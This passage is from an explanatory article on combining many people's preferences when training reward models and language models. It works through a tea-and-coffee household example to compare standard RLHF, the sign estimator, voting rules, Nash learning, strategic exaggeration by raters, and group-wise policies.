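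Standard training does much worse when the new model has to stay close to the one it started from, as developers usually require. Suppose there are three replies, A, B and C, and β is 10. Almost everybody values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but one person in 5,000 values B at 1 and the others at 0. Both A and B nearly always lose to C, but B loses slightly less often because the few people who value it nearly always choose it over C. If nearly all the comparisons involve C, the fitted reward puts B above A. Now suppose the starting model almost never writes C and the new model has to stay close to it. Training then moves the new model towards B, although A has about 500 times the average utility. In examples of this kind, distortion grows exponentially with β.

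This failure depends on a mismatch between the replies people compare and the replies the model can give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly standard training can perform when both sets of replies come from the same source. Their worst cases are also little evidence of how common such groups are, but they show that collecting more one-off answers can't fix the problem.

#### Assuming that disagreement is symmetric

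Aouad and colleagues avoid the bound by assuming that people's preferences are symmetric around the average, so that departures in one direction are as common as equal departures in the other. The option with the higher average reward then wins more than half of the direct comparisons. Their *sign estimator* fits a reward function that agrees with as many individual answers as possible, ignoring how much each option wins by. To use it, developers would only need to replace the loss function when training the reward model.

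The method recovers the order of the average rewards but not their size. If reward is a weighted sum of known features, the method's error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of answers, so halving the error takes about eight times as many answers. Aouad and colleagues tested the method on simulated people modelled on real users, without making their preferences symmetric. The method disagreed with the population's average preferences on 8% of comparisons, against 12% for the standard method. The angle between the estimated and true feature weights fell from 63° to 41°, which is still a large error.

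The tea-and-coffee house shows what happens without symmetry. The average preference favours coffee by 4 points, with six residents 24 points above the average preference for tea and four 36 points below it. Tea wins 50.4% of answers, so the sign estimator picks tea as well. If half the residents preferred tea by 20 points and half preferred coffee by 28, the average would be the same, but the preferences would be symmetric around it. Tea would then win only 46% of answers, and the estimator would correctly pick coffee.

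### When people know that their answers will be combined

A resident who gets their own cup has a strong incentive to answer honestly, because a false answer gets them the wrong drink. The person in a one-person assistance game has the same incentive. But when the robot uses everyone's answers to fill a shared urn, a resident may get a drink they like more by misleading the robot.

Suppose the residents know that the robot will serve the drink with the highest Borda score. A group can then exaggerate its preferences by answering as though they were too strong for it to ever make a mistake.

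| Who exaggerates | Tea | Coffee | Water | Drink served | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.466 | 0.480 | 0.554 | Water | 4.2 |
| Coffee drinkers | 0.426 | 0.547 | 0.528 | Coffee | 2 |
| Everyone | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.500 | Tea | −2 |

The coffee drinkers gain by exaggerating if the tea drinkers don't, and the tea drinkers gain by exaggerating in either case. If both groups exaggerate, the robot serves the drink with the lowest average reward. The coffee drinkers would then do better by always claiming to prefer water to coffee, because water would win with a score of 0.7 and they would get 6 instead of −20. The coffee drinkers' best answer depends on what the tea drinkers do, so the robot can't correct for exaggeration by assuming a fixed amount of it.

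Fickinger and colleagues connect this to a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Suppose a method involves no chance, can lead to at least three outcomes, and gives every person a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Gibbard proved that one person must then decide the outcome alone. If a method uses chance and still gives everyone such a strategy, it must be a random mixture of methods that each either allow only two outcomes or let one person choose among lotteries. For example, the robot could pick a resident at random and serve their favourite drink to all. Nobody would have a reason to lie, but the average reward would be −0.4, far below the 4.2 from serving water.

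The theorem also covers robots that learn by watching. Suppose a robot sweetens a shared pot of tea with the average amount of sugar it sees two people put in their own cups. If one person takes none and the other wants two spoons in the pot, the second has to put four in their own cup to get it. Fickinger and colleagues prove that people can quickly calculate the best misleading demonstration for a widely used family of learning methods, including one form of inverse reinforcement learning, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't protect these methods from manipulation.

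#### Choices that have a price

The person who takes four spoons has to drink the result. Fickinger and colleagues' remedy relies on such consequences by having the robot learn from choices that matter to the people making them. Suppose the loss from a wrong amount of sugar grows with the square of the error, and w is how much the person cares about their own cup relative to the shared pot. If they can only add whole spoons, their best choice is the two spoons they actually want when w is above 0.75, but three spoons when w is 0.5.

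If they can vary the amount smoothly, they always gain by exaggerating a little. At w = 1, their best choice is 2.4 spoons. Fickinger and colleagues' guarantee of honesty therefore holds only if there is a minimum gap between a person's best action and the next best, and the direct consequences are weighted heavily enough that this gap exceeds anything the person could gain by influencing the robot.

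A smaller personal loss from voting dishonestly can still reduce manipulation. Suppose three people vote on three drinks, and a random draw breaks any tie. One voter values the drinks at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two vote for that person's second and third choices. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie with an expected value of 0.33, while switching to the second choice gives 0.4. But if each voter must also drink what they vote for, an honest vote is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, more than the 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 from switching. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that this kind of loss reduces the share of possible preferences open to manipulation from a third to a ninth.

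In their first paper on the subject, Fickinger and colleagues consider people who take turns demonstrating their wishes by operating a robot before it acts for the whole group. The longer they operate it, the more they lose by misrepresenting their wishes. But each person uses the robot for their own benefit during their turn, so longer demonstrations delay the policy that is best for the group.

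People who rate a chatbot's replies usually lose nothing by exaggerating, since they don't have to live with the replies. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from conversation, had a similar problem. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments by sending it many extreme messages. Charging for each message would discourage people who only exaggerate, but not those who enjoy the result enough to pay.

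### Choosing whom to ask

Even honest people differ in how reliable their answers are and how much it costs to ask them. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and Wray (2023) model a learner that decides when to ask for feedback and which of several teachers to ask, where the teachers differ in rationality, expertise and cost. They report that this approach outperformed simpler strategies, and they applied it to several realistic problems.

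For the original kitchen robot, with one person to serve, an 80% reliable answer was worth 3, and a 95% reliable one would be worth 6. If one housemate can report the person's taste with 80% reliability and another with 95%, the robot should ask the second unless doing so reduces the reward by at least 3 more than asking the first.

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) presents a method for choosing conversations and raters together. The method allows for raters being more reliable on some subjects than others, and picks the pair expected to most reduce the overall uncertainty about the reward weights. In the paper's experiments, it produced better reward estimates than choosing only the conversations, only the raters, or neither.

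These gains depend on the teachers judging the same thing. In the house of ten, the coffee drinkers answer more consistently because they care more. A robot that mistook this consistency for expertise would ask only coffee drinkers and conclude that the whole house wants coffee. Although pooling discounts people with strong preferences, choosing only the most consistent respondents can ignore everyone else.

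#### People who are never asked

If the robot asks its questions at breakfast, when all six tea drinkers are up but only one coffee drinker is, tea gets 69% of the answers instead of 50.4%. The standard error is about 5 percentage points after 100 answers and about half a point after 10,000. More answers make the estimate more precise, but it still describes only the people who come to breakfast.

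If the robot knows that the house has four coffee drinkers but has met only one, it can give that person's answers four times the weight. This brings the share back to 50.4% if the other three would answer the same way. Weighting can't help if no coffee drinker comes to breakfast. A hierarchical model would then use its estimate of the group in place of the missing answers, but that estimate would come from tea drinkers.

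Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example that combines a skewed sample with differences in how strongly people prefer one answer to another. A company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions, and its customers are mostly from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose the information is worth −1 to a high-income student and 20 to a low-income one. If 80% of customers have high incomes, its average value is 3.2, yet most customers prefer answers that leave it out. Recruiting more low-income raters would correct the sample, but they could still be a minority, and the comparisons don't record how much more they benefit.

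### Four kinds of remedy in one house

The proposed remedies lead to different choices in the house where the coffee drinkers care twice as much. The table shows what the agent would serve under each remedy, both when water is an option and when it isn't, if the agent had the information that remedy requires.

| Rule | Tea or coffee | Tea, coffee or water | What the robot must know |
|---|---|---|---|
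| Highest average reward | Coffee | Water | Rewards in a common unit |
| Highest average after rescaling each person's rewards to run from 0 to 1 | Tea | Water | Each person's rewards, in any unit |
| Best outcome for the worst-off | Coffee | Water | Rewards with comparable levels |
| Majority vote, without slips | Tea | Tea | Each person's ranking |
| One pooled reward model | Tea | Water | Anonymous comparisons |
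| Nash learning | Tea | Water | Anonymous comparisons |
| A separate drink for each subgroup | Each person's favourite | Each person's favourite | Who belongs to which subgroup |

The two averages differ on tea and coffee because rescaling removes the extra strength of the coffee drinkers' preference. To keep that strength, the robot would have to record who answers and infer from each person's slips how strong their preference is, which again requires assuming that everyone has the same β.

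Protecting the worst-off means judging each drink by how its least happy resident fares and choosing the drink where that resident does best. In the house, that resident gets −20 from tea, −10 from coffee and 3 from water, so the choice is water. Gölz and colleagues mention that some developers of language models have tried a version of this, in which they sort people into clusters, learn a reward model for each, and train the language model to do as well as possible for the cluster that fares worst.

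The rule can give one person a lot of influence. Suppose a tea drinker who hates the local water values it at −11. The robot would then serve coffee, whose worst outcome is −10. That resident gains 1 point, and each of the other five tea drinkers loses 13. The average falls from 2.8 to 2. The rule also rewards exaggeration, because a resident can change the outcome by merely claiming to hate water that much.

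Voting rules don't measure how strongly anyone prefers an option, so they are easier to apply but can still make the original error. Nash learning picks tea over coffee for the same reason the pooled reward model does. It has an advantage when majority preferences form a cycle. For Ann, Ben and Cara, it would serve each drink a third of the time, while a pooled reward model would give all three drinks the same score.

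#### Separate policies for subgroups

Serving each resident their favourite gives an average reward of 14, more than three times the reward from serving water from a shared urn. It also removes much of the residents' reason to lie. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn such subgroups from people's answers, but their method needs many labelled answers from every member. One anonymous answer from each person doesn't provide enough information to sort people into subgroups.

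The robot may instead know something about people that only partly predicts their taste, such as which floor they live on. Suppose four tea drinkers and one coffee drinker live upstairs, and two tea drinkers and three coffee drinkers live downstairs. With an urn on each floor, the best choices are tea upstairs, which averages 4, and coffee downstairs, which averages 8. Pooled comparisons within each floor would identify both choices. The average for the house rises from 4.2 to 6, but the coffee drinker upstairs now gets −20 and would have been better off with a single urn of water for the whole house.

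*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the distortion bound to groups of this kind. Developers name the groups in advance, for example by age or by whether someone works from home, and the groups can overlap. Overlap makes the problem hard because someone who belongs to several groups can still receive only one policy. For six groups, training a separate policy for every combination of memberships could require 64 policies, with little data to train each one.

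Their algorithm keeps one candidate policy for each group and gives each user a weighted mixture of their groups' candidates. After each answer, it adjusts the candidates and weights for all of that user's groups. They prove that every named group eventually gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole. The number of answers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but a group half as large needs about twice as many answers in total. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite and the policy can choose it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

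They tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, turning each person's ratings into one simulated comparison for training. They then measured distortion in six overlapping groups of people the algorithm hadn't seen, and took the figure for the worst-served group each time. A second test used ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", which Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 had produced while playing different personas.

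| Method | Worst-group distortion, coffee | Worst-group distortion, answers |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that depends on a user's groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| The same algorithm, one policy for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning, one policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Each option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Serving the four coffees equally often was better for the worst-off group than either method that learned a single policy. Those methods raised the average for the population but lowered it for several groups. The coffee figures are all close to 1 partly because every policy, including the benchmark, had to stay near an equal mixture.

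The main tests assumed that people always choose the option they rated higher, a case for which the theory gives no guarantee. When the tests allowed for realistic mistakes, the group-based policy still did better on the coffees, scoring 1.09 against 1.27 for Nash learning. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at part of the data, and some of the groups had tastes that differed from the average. The theory gives no guarantee to minorities that nobody thinks to name as a group or to people missing from the sample.
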